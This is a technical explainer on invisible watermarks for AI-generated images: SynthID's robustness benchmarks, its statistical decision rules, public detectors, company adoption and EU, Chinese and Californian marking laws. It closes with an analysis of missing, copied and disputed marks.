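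Six of the seven rival systems lost about half or more of their marks to the harshest spatial edits, which supports Cao and colleagues' argument that geometric changes are a weakness of marks added after generation. But SynthID-O is also a post-processing system and lost almost none, so the weakness comes from how designers have trained these systems and can be overcome. DeepMind's comparison includes no in-generation watermarks, so it cannot show which approach is more robust overall. Gowal and colleagues point out that the evidence for in-generation marks is also incomplete. The tests of Gaussian Shading, one of the best-known schemes, left out rotations and flips.

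DeepMind built the winning system, chose the edits and ran the comparison. It tested the rival systems as released, and some had never been trained for flips or small rotations. DeepMind considers listing such edits and training for them a central part of its work. The choice of edits greatly affects the results. In Meta's tests for Pixel Seal, InvisMark read 94% of its bits after a crop, a brightness change and JPEG compression together, but in DeepMind's tests it read 57% after combined edits of random strength.

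Other test choices favoured the rivals. Most rivals have no usable presence score, so Gowal and colleagues counted matching bits and assumed the verifier already knew the payload, which is easier than searching a register. They also repeated the test with each system at its preferred image size, in case 512 pixels suited SynthID-O best. SynthID-O's results did not change, and no rival detected more than 87% of its marks at random strength or more than 80% at the harshest.

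The lead is too large for these choices to explain all of it, but outsiders cannot easily repeat the comparison because Google has not published SynthID-O's networks. The strictest false positive rate in the benchmark is also only 0.1%. A verifier that allowed only one false alarm in a million would detect fewer marks, but the table does not show how many.

SynthID-O's payload was less robust than its presence score. The decoder read every bit correctly in unedited pictures. Across all edits at their harshest, it read 98.07% of bits correctly, an average of fewer than three errors in 136 bits. After the harshest combined edits, it read 89.46% correctly, or about 14 errors. These figures are without error correction.

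### From a score to a verdict

The decoder's score has no fixed scale, so a verifier can't interpret it without knowing what scores unmarked pictures usually get. The binomial matching test avoids this problem by assuming that a decoder outputs random bits for an unmarked image, but real decoders don't. Gowal and colleagues instead compare a new picture's score with those of a calibration set, a group of pictures whose watermark status they already know. From this comparison they compute conformal p-values, which depend only on where the new score ranks and make no assumption about how scores are distributed.

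The verifier starts by supposing that the picture is unmarked. If n is the number of unmarked calibration images, the p-value is

p₀ = (1 + number of unmarked calibration images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If the verifier has 999 unmarked images and none scores as high as the new picture, p₀ = (1 + 0) / 1,000, or 0.1%. If nine score at least as high, p₀ = (1 + 9) / 1,000, or 1%.

If the new picture is unmarked and comes from the same kind of source as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. A verifier that declares a mark whenever p₀ is 0.1% or less will therefore wrongly flag at most 0.1% of unmarked pictures.

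The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), however high the new picture scores. To claim that an unmarked picture would score this high only one time in a million, the verifier needs at least 999,999 unmarked calibration images, none of which scores as high. Collecting them takes care, since the web now contains billions of marked pictures. If ten of them slipped into the calibration set and scored as high as the new picture, p₀ could not fall below 11 in a million. The binomial formula needs no calibration images and can give far smaller p-values, but it assumes random bits, whereas a conformal p-value is based on the decoder's results for real pictures.

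The method assumes that new pictures resemble the calibration set. If a verifier calibrated on photographs and then checked company logos, the guarantee would not apply. Even with a well-mixed set, the 0.1% false-positive rate is an average over all kinds of picture, and one unusual kind could have a much higher rate. Gowal and colleagues can update the calibration set as the pictures they see change, and can add edited copies of the same images. Adding edited copies doubles the guaranteed limit on false positives, although they never saw the actual rate rise.

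The probability that a picture is unmarked also depends on how common marked pictures are among those checked, so the p-value alone doesn't give it. Suppose a website checks a million pictures, of which 1,000 carry the mark. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag nearly all of those 1,000 and about 1,000 unmarked ones, so about half the flagged pictures would be unmarked. A picture with the same p-value is much more likely to be marked if there are other reasons to suspect it.

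### When the verifier abstains

A low p₀ is evidence for the mark, but a high one is weak evidence against it, because heavy editing may have pushed a marked picture's score down. Gowal and colleagues therefore calculate another p-value from the opposite assumption, that the picture is marked:

p₁ = (1 + number of marked calibration images that score as low or lower) / (n + 1)

A small p₁ means that marked pictures rarely score this low. In the example below, the verifier has 999 unmarked and 999 marked calibration images. It rejects the hypothesis that the image is unmarked when p₀ is 0.1% or less, and the hypothesis that it is marked when p₁ is 1% or less.

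| New picture | Unmarked images scoring as high | p₀ | Marked images scoring as low | p₁ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1% | 400 | 40.1% | Marked |
| B | 30 | 3.1% | 4 | 0.5% | Not marked |
| C | 5 | 0.6% | 20 | 2.1% | Undecided |

Picture C scores higher than almost every unmarked image and lower than almost every marked one, so the verifier can't rule out either possibility at the chosen error limits. With a single threshold, it would have to call the picture marked or unmarked. Abstaining lets it control both error rates at once, but leaves some pictures without an answer, and stricter limits leave more. A verifier with only 999 calibration images that allowed at most one false positive in a million could never declare any picture marked.

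The same approach works for the payload. The decoder gives each bit a separate score, which the verifier can rank among the scores from marked calibration images in which that bit was known to be 0 or 1. To test a particular payload, the verifier checks whether any bit's score is strong enough evidence against it. With 136 bits, one or two will look suspicious by chance, so the verifier has to correct for the number of comparisons. In a standard method by Sture Holm, which Gowal and colleagues cite, the most suspicious bit counts only if its p-value is below the overall limit divided by the number of bits. For a limit of 1% and 136 bits, that threshold is one in 13,600, so the verifier would need more than 13,000 calibration images before any single bit could rule out a payload.

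A test this cautious rarely rejects the true payload, but it may accept several false ones, especially after edits have weakened the bits. An error-correcting code makes false acceptances less likely. If more than one payload passes, the verifier can abstain. Gowal and colleagues find that the number of accepted payloads is often a good indication of whether someone has tampered with the picture.

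### Why the encoder is harder to replace than the decoder

Google cannot re-mark pictures that have left its service. If it introduced a better encoder, those pictures would still carry the old pattern, and Google would have to keep detecting it. The encoder therefore determines the version of a watermark. Google can replace the decoder at any time, because it runs on Google's own servers, and a better decoder can find marks in pictures posted years ago.

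For this reason, Gowal and colleagues treat a flaw in the encoder as more serious than a flaw in the decoder. For example, if the encoder writes patterns so alike that somebody could learn to copy them, a later decoder cannot make the existing patterns more varied. A new encoder would help only pictures made after its release.

Google expects several versions of SynthID-Image to be in use at once as the system improves. Each version adds computation and more chances for error. If a verifier tested every picture for five versions, with a false positive rate of 0.1% for each, the overall rate could reach 0.5%. To bring it back to 0.1%, the verifier would have to be stricter with each version and would miss more watermarks. A weakness in one version can also persist in the next if designers build on the old networks.

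If a certain kind of unmarked picture begins to cause false alarms, engineers can add examples of it to the calibration set, which raises the score that counts as a match. This is quicker than retraining. The same file may get a different answer after such an update, so a journalist or lawyer who relies on a result as evidence should keep the file and the date of the check with it.

### Checks by outsiders in 2026

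SynthID's best-known success came in July 2026, when the fact-checking site Snopes found its watermark in a picture that had spread on Reddit and X. The picture appeared to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed, and the public had hardly seen him since an emergency call in June. According to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the mark had survived screenshots across platforms. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) calls the case an unusual real-world demonstration. It shows that the mark can survive ordinary sharing, but not how often it does, because successes like this make the news and lost marks usually go unnoticed.

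Meta's rival watermark did worse in a Reuters analysis, where Meta's public detector missed Meta's own images after cropping, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI detector can't catch its own cropped fakes*. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. In the benchmark, Meta's Watermark Anything and Video Seal also lost many of their marks after spatial edits.

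In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) used Gemini, Google's chatbot, to check for a SynthID mark in a picture posted by the White House's official X account, which shows the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying, and in an earlier photograph in which she is not crying. The reporters also uploaded a cropped and re-encoded copy of the White House picture to test the mark's robustness. Gemini gave contradictory answers about whether the White House picture carried the mark.

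A later test suggests one way this can happen. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, used two pairs of files: a robot image generated by Gemini and a phone photograph, and a short Gemini video and a real one. In each of four chats, Schenk uploaded a real and a generated file in turn and asked each time whether the file had a SynthID watermark. In every chat Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file. It reported a real photograph as watermarked if it followed a generated image, and a generated video as unwatermarked if it followed a real one. Colleagues reproduced the error with other files. On 16 July a Google representative said that a fix had reached all users, and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm it.

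The fault was probably in how the chatbot relayed results, since the order of the files should not affect a watermark decoder. DeepMind's benchmark measures only the decoder, so it would not reveal such an error. A user who had checked a single file in a fresh chat would have avoided it. Google now limits users to one file at a time, according to its help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. It also advises cropping screenshots tightly, presumably because the decoder would otherwise examine the surrounding page as well.

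False alarms are more worrying for people whose photographs are real. In October 2026 Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Some of these labels may have been correct, because Google Photos adds the mark to pictures edited with some of its AI tools, and someone may post such a picture without knowing about the edit. But Google then updated the detector, which suggests that at least some of the labels were wrong. The false positive rate can't be calculated from these five cases without knowing how many unmarked images the detector had checked.

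None of these checks measures how often the mark survives everyday edits or how often the detector raises a false alarm. Measuring either would take a large test. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester would have to run about 3,000 unmarked pictures through the detector without a false alarm. Google opened its detector to the public on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). But *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the service bars bulk queries, so an outside researcher would need Google's cooperation to run a test that large.

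## Why companies mark generated images: the spread of SynthID and the EU marking duty

SynthID began on 29 August 2023 as a trial for a limited group of customers using Google's image generator, Imagen, through its cloud service, Vertex AI. Five weeks earlier, according to Rijo, several large technology companies had promised at the White House to work on ways to show where AI content comes from. Three years later, OpenAI and Apple also put SynthID in pictures, and anyone with a suitable account can check for it. EU law now requires some machine-readable mark on generated images.

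### Google's count

Google has published a running total, though not always in the same units:

| Date | Google's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | over 10 billion | pieces of content |
| October 2025 | over 10 billion | images and video frames |
| November 2025 | over 20 billion | pieces of content |
| May 2026 | over 100 billion | images and videos |
| October 2026 | over 180 billion | images and videos |

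The first two rows count different units, so they don't necessarily show five months without growth. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second is one piece of content but 240 video frames. The October 2025 figure comes from Gowal and colleagues, and the next from Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*.

The last three rows are easier to compare. "Pieces of content" includes images and videos, so Google had marked at most about 20 billion images and videos by November 2025. Six months later, the total for images and videos alone was over 100 billion, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. Google then marked about 80 billion more in the 141 days to 7 October 2026, or roughly 570 million a day.

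Constantin (2026) reports in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that Google receives more than a million requests a day to check for the mark through Search, Chrome and the Gemini app. That is about one check for every 570 images and videos that Google marks. At that volume, even a small false positive rate would affect many people.

Thairath Online's *Google Allows Users to Toggle AI Watermarks on Images, Videos, and Music* (2026) reports that since August, users of Gemini and Google's Flow app have been able to turn off visible watermarks, but the invisible SynthID watermark and the C2PA metadata stay in the file.

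### OpenAI adopts a competitor's watermark

OpenAI announced on 19 May 2026 that it would add SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding assistant Codex and its API, through which other companies' software uses its models. It had previously used visible watermarks in its video generator Sora and an audio watermark in its speech system Voice Engine. It had also attached Content Credentials to its images since 2024, beginning with DALL·E 3.

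OpenAI kept the Content Credentials because the signed metadata gives more detail, such as which tool made a picture and when. It added SynthID because the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

Not every image has both. OpenAI says in its help pages that coverage can vary with the product, the model, the file type, the export method and the date of the image.

OpenAI released its public checking tool on the same day. The tool gives a positive result if an image has either a SynthID mark from OpenAI or Content Credentials signed by OpenAI, so a DALL·E 3 picture from 2024, which has no SynthID mark, should still pass if its metadata is intact.

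If the tool finds neither, it doesn't conclude that the image came from somewhere else. DeepMind's decision rule can find strong evidence that an image is unmarked, but an unmarked image may still be OpenAI's, for example because it dates from before May 2026. A better watermark decoder would not change this. The tool can therefore confirm that OpenAI's software made an image but cannot rule it out, so a person accused of passing off a ChatGPT image as a photograph cannot use the tool to clear themselves.

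On 31 July OpenAI extended SynthID to audio and let developers use its checker through an API, with higher limits for organisations that apply. This may make the checker easier for outsiders to evaluate than Google's public detector, which doesn't allow bulk queries. A researcher with a high enough limit could run several thousand unmarked photographs through OpenAI's checker and count the false alarms.

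### One detector for several companies

Google's *SynthID Detector* announced a website for checking files in May 2025, but only journalists, media professionals and researchers could use it. Google added image checks for the public to the Gemini app that November and to Search the following May. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) explains that after OpenAI adopted SynthID, each company's public checker still detected only that company's marks, so someone with an image of unknown origin had to try both.

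On 7 October 2026 Google opened the SynthID Detector website to everyone. It finds marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google said Apple would follow "soon". The service is free, but users have to sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. A Google representative confirmed to Simons that those three are the only options.

A positive result alone does not show how much of a picture AI generated. The wording of Google's sample result, "was made or edited with Google AI", covers both a wholly artificial picture and a photograph with a small AI edit. The result also includes a warning that the file may have changed since. The detector can highlight the parts of a picture more likely to carry the mark, which may help when somebody has pasted a generated object into a real scene.

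The partners are at different stages, and not all of them mark still images:

- **Nvidia** uses SynthID for video from its Cosmos models, which simulate physical scenes.
- **Kakao**, the South Korean company behind the messaging app KakaoTalk, announced its adoption on 20 May 2026. Kakao (2026) planned to mark the output of its image model Kanana-Kollage and its video model Kanana-Kinema from the second half of the year, starting with a KakaoTalk feature that turns users' pictures into short videos.
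- **ElevenLabs**, which makes synthetic speech, was among the adopters that Google named in May, but Constantin does not list it among the companies whose marks the detector finds.
- **Apple** announced in June 2026 that it would use SynthID, and its marks have since begun to appear.

KBY Technologies' *iOS 27.2 Invisible AI Watermark in Photos*, which draws on tests by the magazine Macworld, reports that the detector returns "cannot verify" for a ChatGPT picture, even though Google lists OpenAI as a partner. The picture may have been made before OpenAI adopted SynthID, or the detector may have missed the mark. A "cannot verify" result therefore doesn't show that a picture came from a company outside the partnership.

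### Apple marks edited photographs

Apple (2026) said in June that images made with Image Playground, and photographs edited with its AI tools, would carry a hidden SynthID watermark. The marking starts with version 27.2 of its operating systems and covers five tools. Image Playground and Image Wand create pictures, Clean Up removes unwanted objects from a photograph, Extend adds scenery beyond its edges, and Spatial Reframing changes the angle of view and fills in areas the camera did not capture.

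An unedited iPhone photograph gets no mark, and older pictures gain one only if their owner edits them again with one of these tools. But if someone uses Clean Up to remove a litter bin from a beach photo, a detector will report the picture as AI-modified, even though a person took it. A positive SynthID result on an Apple picture is therefore very weak evidence that a machine composed it.

WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026) notes that the iPhone adds the mark but has no function for reading it. Apple sends users to Google's detector instead, so they depend on another company to check pictures from their own phones.

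### Amazon, Meta, Adobe and Microsoft

Amazon marked images with its own watermark before most of its competitors. When its cloud division, AWS, introduced detection for its Titan Image Generator, customers could upload a picture in the console of Bedrock, the AWS service for AI models. The detector also recognised images from customised versions of Titan. Amazon's later generator, Nova Canvas, also watermarks every image and adds Content Credentials. AWS says that detection is available for it too, but Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a post on a personal blog about AWS certification, found no page in the current user guide and no operation in the API reference for running a detector. Customers may therefore have no documented way to check for the watermark.

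AWS's *Nova Canvas* gives 30 September 2026 as the model's end-of-life date. The model's images will circulate for years after that, and their watermarks will be useful only if someone keeps the decoder running.

Meta marks images from its Muse Image models and offers a public checker for them. Reuters found that the checker missed Meta's own images after cropping. Google's detector does not read Meta's marks.

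Adobe attaches Content Credentials to pictures from its generator Firefly. Its provenance system uses TrustMark to recover credentials that a file has lost. Anyone can run TrustMark's public decoder, but the identifier it reads is useful only with the register that holds the matching record.

Microsoft hides an identifier in images made with the AI features of the Windows programs Paint and Photos. The software engineer Xusheng Li discovered this by reverse-engineering the programs. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* reports that the mark is separate from the visible Copilot logo and appears even in images generated on the user's own computer. Li found that even when a PC runs the image model itself, the program sends the prompt to Microsoft, which checks it for forbidden content. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft's reply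 contains a unique identifier, which Watermarker.dll then hides in the pixels. The identifier is a GUID, Microsoft's name for the kind of number that InvisMark was built to carry, but this doesn't prove that Paint uses InvisMark.

In Microsoft 365, visible or audible AI notices on video and audio are optional, but Microsoft adds information about the use of AI to the file's metadata even when the notices are off.

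| Company | Mark in generated images | Who can read it | What it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID, and Content Credentials in many tools | Anyone, through Gemini, Search, Chrome or Google's detector | Google's tools |
| OpenAI | SynthID and Content Credentials | Anyone, through OpenAI's checker or Google's detector | OpenAI's tools |
| Apple | SynthID, from version 27.2 | Anyone who signs in to Google's detector | Apple's AI tools, including photo edits |
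| Amazon (Nova Canvas) | Its own watermark and Content Credentials | Amazon; customers have no documented method | An Amazon model |
| Meta (Muse Image) | Its own watermark | Anyone, through Meta's checker | Meta's models |
| Adobe | Content Credentials, with TrustMark to recover them | Anyone, with the public decoder | A signed record of the picture |
| Microsoft (Paint, Photos) | An identifier in the pixels | Microsoft, which issues the identifiers | One request to Microsoft's server |

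### What Article 50(2) requires

Google's SynthID watermark is older than the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, so the Act cannot explain why companies began to mark images, but it does make marking a legal duty. Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to mark generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Under a separate rule, Article 50(4), anyone who uses such systems professionally and publishes deepfakes must add a disclosure that people can see.

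According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the EU marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

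The Act lets providers choose the technique. Its preamble mentions watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proofs, logs and fingerprints as possible methods. The chosen method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost and the state of the art. That qualification is necessary because no watermark survives every edit, but it leaves room for dispute. A regulator could ask why a provider uses a mark that fails after a simple crop when other marks survive cropping in benchmarks.

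Systems that only assist with standard editing, or that do not substantially alter the user's material, are exempt. Automatic brightness correction is clearly exempt, but removing a stranger from a holiday photograph is harder to classify. Apple avoids having to classify such edits by marking every picture that Clean Up has changed, while Google may leave very small Magic Editor edits unmarked.

The duty also applies to free and open-source systems, because the Act's exemption for them excludes systems covered by Article 50. It will be hard to enforce for models like Stable Diffusion, because users can skip the watermarking step. Before the duty applied, Rijsbosch and colleagues found no invisible watermark in images from most of the services they tested, so many smaller providers probably had to add marking for the first time.

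### The Code of Practice

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 June 2026 to show companies what would count as sufficient marking. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments.

For images, the Code calls for two layers, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark in the picture itself. OpenAI had adopted this combination three weeks earlier for the same reason. A provider can add a third layer, either fingerprinting or logging (keeping a record of what its system has produced), which can still work after the first two have failed.

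The Code also contains commitments on detection, because a mark is of little use to the public if only its maker can read it. Under the first draft, from December 2025, each provider would offer a free interface or a public detector for checking whether its system had made a file. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's checkers fit that description, but Amazon's undocumented detector would not. Microsoft's hidden identifier would meet it only if Microsoft also offered a way to check for it.

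Signing the Code creates no duties beyond those in the Act. Enforcement is more predictable for signatories, because regulators will concentrate on whether they keep to the Code, whereas other companies must show their compliance in some other way. OpenAI cites its commitments under the Code as a reason for extending its marks to text, which it began doing in the EU on 5 October. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years because marking and detection techniques change quickly.

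### China and California

China's labelling rules have applied since 1 September 2025 and go further than the EU's in some respects. Services must add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, which gives the service's name or code and a reference number for the content. The rules encourage watermarks in the content itself but don't require them. Platforms must check for the hidden label when users upload files, and a service that supplies a picture without a visible label at a user's request must keep a log for at least six months, including information on who received the picture. California's legislature postponed its AI Transparency Act from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU duty. The act requires generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. The disclosure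 must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Violations carry a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a new violation. Further duties follow for large online platforms in 2027 and for camera makers in 2028. China's logs can be used to trace a person, whereas California forbids the detection tools to reveal personal information found in a file.

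### Marks that name a service and marks that lead to a user

If two people both say they made the lighthouse picture with ChatGPT, OpenAI's checker would give both the same result, that OpenAI's tools generated the image. OpenAI says the checker doesn't identify who created the content or why. Google's detector and Meta's checker couldn't settle the dispute either, because they too only connect the picture with a company's tools.

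Something in the picture could still identify the customer. SynthID-O's payload has 136 bits, which is ample for an account number, and Google lets its partners decide how to use them. The companies that run the public detectors choose what those detectors report. A service may also find the customer without the watermark, by searching its logs for the request that produced the picture. In either case, anyone who wants to prove that the picture is theirs needs the service's cooperation.

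Microsoft's identifier comes closer to revealing who made an image, because it is different for each request. Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* argues that the identifier is tied to the user's account and that the EU's rules do not require this. The article is right about the rules, since Article 50(2) is satisfied if a machine can tell that AI made the picture. The link to an account is harder to establish. Li's work shows that Microsoft's server issues a unique number and that the program hides it in the image, but examining software on a user's computer cannot show what Microsoft stores on its servers, or for how long. If Microsoft records which account received each number, it could identify years later who requested a picture.

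The same record could help an honest user show that they had requested a picture before anyone else published it, or expose somebody who shared a satirical image anonymously. Paint users did not choose between these uses, and Office Watch complains that Microsoft's support page does not explain the identifier.

### The reasons companies give

Most companies describe the mark as a way of telling people that AI was involved. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* gives the aim as "transparency and trust" in generative AI, and Apple says it wants to identify pictures that AI has generated or edited. OpenAI wants to give context to journalists assessing a source, platforms moderating content and ordinary viewers. Kakao cites deepfakes, misinformation and South Korea's AI Basic Act, which introduced a labelling system in 2026, and says its use of SynthID goes beyond what that law requires. Meta named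 transparency about AI as one of its priorities for the US midterms in November 2026, according to EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union publication.

In May 2026 Google launched a detection service for businesses, which recognises content from Google's models and some others. Google suggests using it to sort social media feeds, label synthetic media and prevent insurance fraud. An insurer that receives a photograph of a dented car needs to know whether the dent is real more than who generated the picture.

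Copyright is largely missing from these explanations, except Amazon's. AWS says the watermark in Nova Canvas is meant to reduce misinformation, "assist with copyright protection" and track how people use the content. The detector, however, only checks whether an Amazon Nova model generated the image. That check could help someone show that a picture offered as a photograph is artificial, or help a company keep generated pictures separate from its licensed photographs. It could not show which Amazon customer made the picture, because every customer's images carry the mark.

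Adobe's system is better suited to a creator's claim because TrustMark's identifier leads to a signed record that can name the creator. Adobe can offer this because many of its customers are photographers and designers who want public credit for their work. OpenAI and Google instead mark images for people who come across them later and want to know whether AI made them.

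## Missing, copied and contradictory marks

A verifier can reach the wrong conclusion about where an image came from even when the encoder and decoder work as designed. Most images have no mark, and some have a mark copied from another image. Two people can each show their own mark in the same image, and an image's signed metadata can contradict its watermark.

### When the detector finds nothing

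*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* reports that a survey of 50 image services by Rijsbosch and colleagues found only 38% marked their output adequately. That figure must include other kinds of marking, since the researchers found invisible watermarks in only eight services. The share of images marked adequately may be higher, because the figure counts each service equally and the largest ones now mark their output.

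Suppose a newspaper checks 1,000 pictures, half of them AI-generated, and 38% of the generated ones (190 pictures) carry a mark that its detector can read. If the detector finds 90% of these marks, it flags 171 pictures. Of the 829 it doesn't flag, 329 are AI-generated, so not finding a mark lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated only from 50% to about 40%.

If s is the share of generated images that carry a readable mark and d is the detection rate, a negative result multiplies the odds that an image is AI-generated by

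1 − s · d

This ignores false alarms, which hardly change the result. In the newspaper's case the factor is 0.66. A perfect detector would lower the share of generated pictures among the unflagged ones only from 40% to 38%. If generators marked 90% of their images, the original detector would lower it to 16%. The value of s also depends on which marks the detector can read. If a checker reads only one company's marks, and that company makes a tenth of the generated pictures, a negative result lowers the chance that a picture is generated from 50% to only about 48%.

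A missing mark is much stronger evidence against a claim that names a particular service. Suppose someone says she downloaded a picture yesterday from a service that marks every image, and offers the untouched file as proof. In DeepMind's benchmark, every system detected at least 99.9% of its marks in unedited pictures, so a missing mark would reduce the odds that her story is true about a thousandfold. It would be much weaker evidence if she had only a heavily edited copy. At the benchmark's harshest settings, Watermark Anything missed 17% of its marks, so a missing mark would reduce the odds only about sixfold.

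Research has shown that a determined person can remove many kinds of invisible watermark. Failing to find one is therefore least informative when someone had a reason to hide where the image came from.

### A mark on the wrong image

Someone can also copy a mark onto an image that the mark's owner never marked. This could make an AI company seem responsible for a harmful picture that its model did not produce, or make a counterfeit look like an artist's work. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSeal*, consider copying a mark worse than removing one, which only leaves a picture without a known source.

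The false positive rates in the earlier sections don't measure this risk, because they describe unmarked images that match by chance. If somebody has copied the mark, the decoder reads a real payload correctly and the verifier reports a confident match, so Pixel Seal's odds of one in 10⁵⁰ don't apply.

*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) defines unforgeability, which such a system lacks. A scheme is unforgeable if nobody can produce content that traces to a source without knowing that source's secret key. Few of the systems described so far have such a key. Some have public encoders, and a company that keeps its encoder private relies on nobody being able to imitate the encoder's output.

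In 2024 Jiang and colleagues thought outsiders would still find it difficult to copy a particular user's mark because they would not know that user's payload. In *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders could copy marks in several neural systems, and that training a mark to survive more edits can make it easier to copy. Robustness can also cause a false attribution without any copying. If someone replaces a face in a marked picture, a robust mark survives and still identifies the service or person behind the original.

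Because watermarks can be copied, a person who did make an abusive image can also deny it. If the image carries their account's payload, they can claim that somebody else put it there, and the payload alone is not enough to disprove this.

**Marks that depend on the image.** One defence against copying is to make each pattern fit only its own picture. Google trains SynthID's encoder to do this, although training can't guarantee that a transferred pattern will fail. Gowal and colleagues also add some randomness to the patterns, so that similar but not identical pictures get different marks. Zhang and colleagues train their encoder so that the added pattern, separated from its picture, reveals as little of the payload as possible. In their tests, this made copying much less successful without reducing robustness.

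Gowal and colleagues suggest accepting a picture only if it has the right payload and also matches a stored fingerprint. If somebody put the lighthouse picture's mark on a photograph of a riot, the payload would lead to the lighthouse record, but the fingerprints would not match. Gowal and colleagues expect that the provider would have to delete old fingerprints to limit storage and false matches, which would make the fingerprint check impossible for those pictures. A fingerprint that tolerates cropping and compression may also tolerate a small edit that changes what the picture means. Zhou and colleagues add that researchers have given visibly different pictures the same fingerprint.

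**Keys and signatures.** A provider can also use cryptography to control who can create a valid payload. The simplest version computes a different payload for each picture from a secret key and the original image. Zhang and colleagues point out that the verifier then needs the original to recompute the payload, which rules out blind detection, and that this still doesn't stop copying.

Encryption mainly hides the information in a payload. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines encryption with error correction for an in-generation watermark. It mixes each message with a new 64-bit random number, so the same user ID gives a different bit string in every picture and outsiders cannot use the payloads to link a user's images. The false positive rate is below one in 100,000. Nobody can create a new valid payload without the key, but someone who copied an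 entire encrypted payload to another picture would still produce a match. Preventing this requires a check on the picture's content as well as encryption.

MetaSeal makes that connection with a digital signature. The owner has a private key for signing and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures. The system works in five steps:

1. An image-captioning model writes a short description of the picture.
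2. The owner signs the description with the private key, which produces a 512-bit signature.
3. A program turns the description and the signature into a QR code.
4. A neural network hides the QR code in the picture.
5. The verifier runs the same network in reverse to recover the code, and checks the signature with the public key.

The verifier doesn't need a register, and nobody without the private key can sign a new description. But the signature check does not detect a code copied whole from another picture, because the copied description and signature still match each other. The verifier therefore also has to compare the description with the picture. A riot photograph with a signed description of a lighthouse would fail that comparison, but another picture of a lighthouse might pass. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an overly general description could be reused, and that one tied too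 closely to the pixels would fail after harmless edits.

A signature, like an identifier in a register, must be recovered without a single wrong bit. When Zhou and colleagues trained HiDDeN with a 512-bit message, it never learned to read the message reliably. MetaSeal's QR code has 53 by 53 squares, about 88 times as many as the 32 bits that HiDDeN carried in the same tests, and includes its own error correction. MetaSeal's network recovered the code perfectly from unedited pictures, at a PSNR of about 34 dB. Zhou and colleagues claim only some robustness to ordinary changes such as compression. Tampering visibly damages the recovered QR code, and that damage can serve as evidence.

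SynthID's verifier can abstain when several payloads fit an image. This is sensible when a mark is damaged, but it would not guard against a cleanly copied mark, which would fit only one payload.

### Two owners, two marks

In the mid-1990s researchers commonly believed that an author could prove ownership by embedding a mark before publication and later showing that it was there. Scott Craver, Nasir Memon, Boon-Lock Yeo and Minerva Yeung challenged this in *Can Invisible Watermarks Resolve Rightful Ownerships*, an IBM research report that became a conference paper in 1997. Craver, Memon and colleagues concluded in a longer version, *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques* (1998), that in certain applications existing watermarks alone could not settle who owned a work. Ratakonda, Dugad and Ahuja pointed out that even a mark nobody can erase doesn't necessarily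 establish ownership.

The following example shows the problem. Ana and Ben both want to license the lighthouse picture to a calendar publisher.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March 2026 | Ana makes the picture, keeps the unmarked original and embeds her mark in a copy |
| 9 March | Ana publishes the marked copy |
| 14 May | Ben downloads it and adds his own mark |
| 1 July | Both claim the picture, and each shows a mark in it |

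The publisher finds both marks in Ben's version, so the marks alone don't settle the dispute. Ana might still win by producing her unmarked original. If it lacks Ben's mark, and the image Ben presents as his original contains her mark, then his version must come from hers.

Craver and colleagues showed that this comparison can fail. With several schemes of the time, a dishonest claimant could produce a counterfeit original and a counterfeit mark that also seemed to be present in the true owner's original. Each claimant could then find their own mark in the other's file, a situation researchers call an ownership deadlock. A date of 20 February on Ben's file would not settle the dispute, because he could have set it himself.

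Craver and colleagues proposed marks that depend on a hash of the original. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the hash completely. According to *Watermarking schemes provably secure against copy and ambiguity attacks*, other researchers later broke both of the systems Craver's group proposed. Adelsbach and Sadeghi explain in *Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works* that designs of this kind offer little security unless the false positive rate is very low.

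Where a second mark overwrites the first, as with TrustMark, the decoder would find only Ben's mark and give a wrong answer rather than a deadlock. *The Self-Re-Watermarking Trap* (2026) proposes training that keeps the first mark readable.

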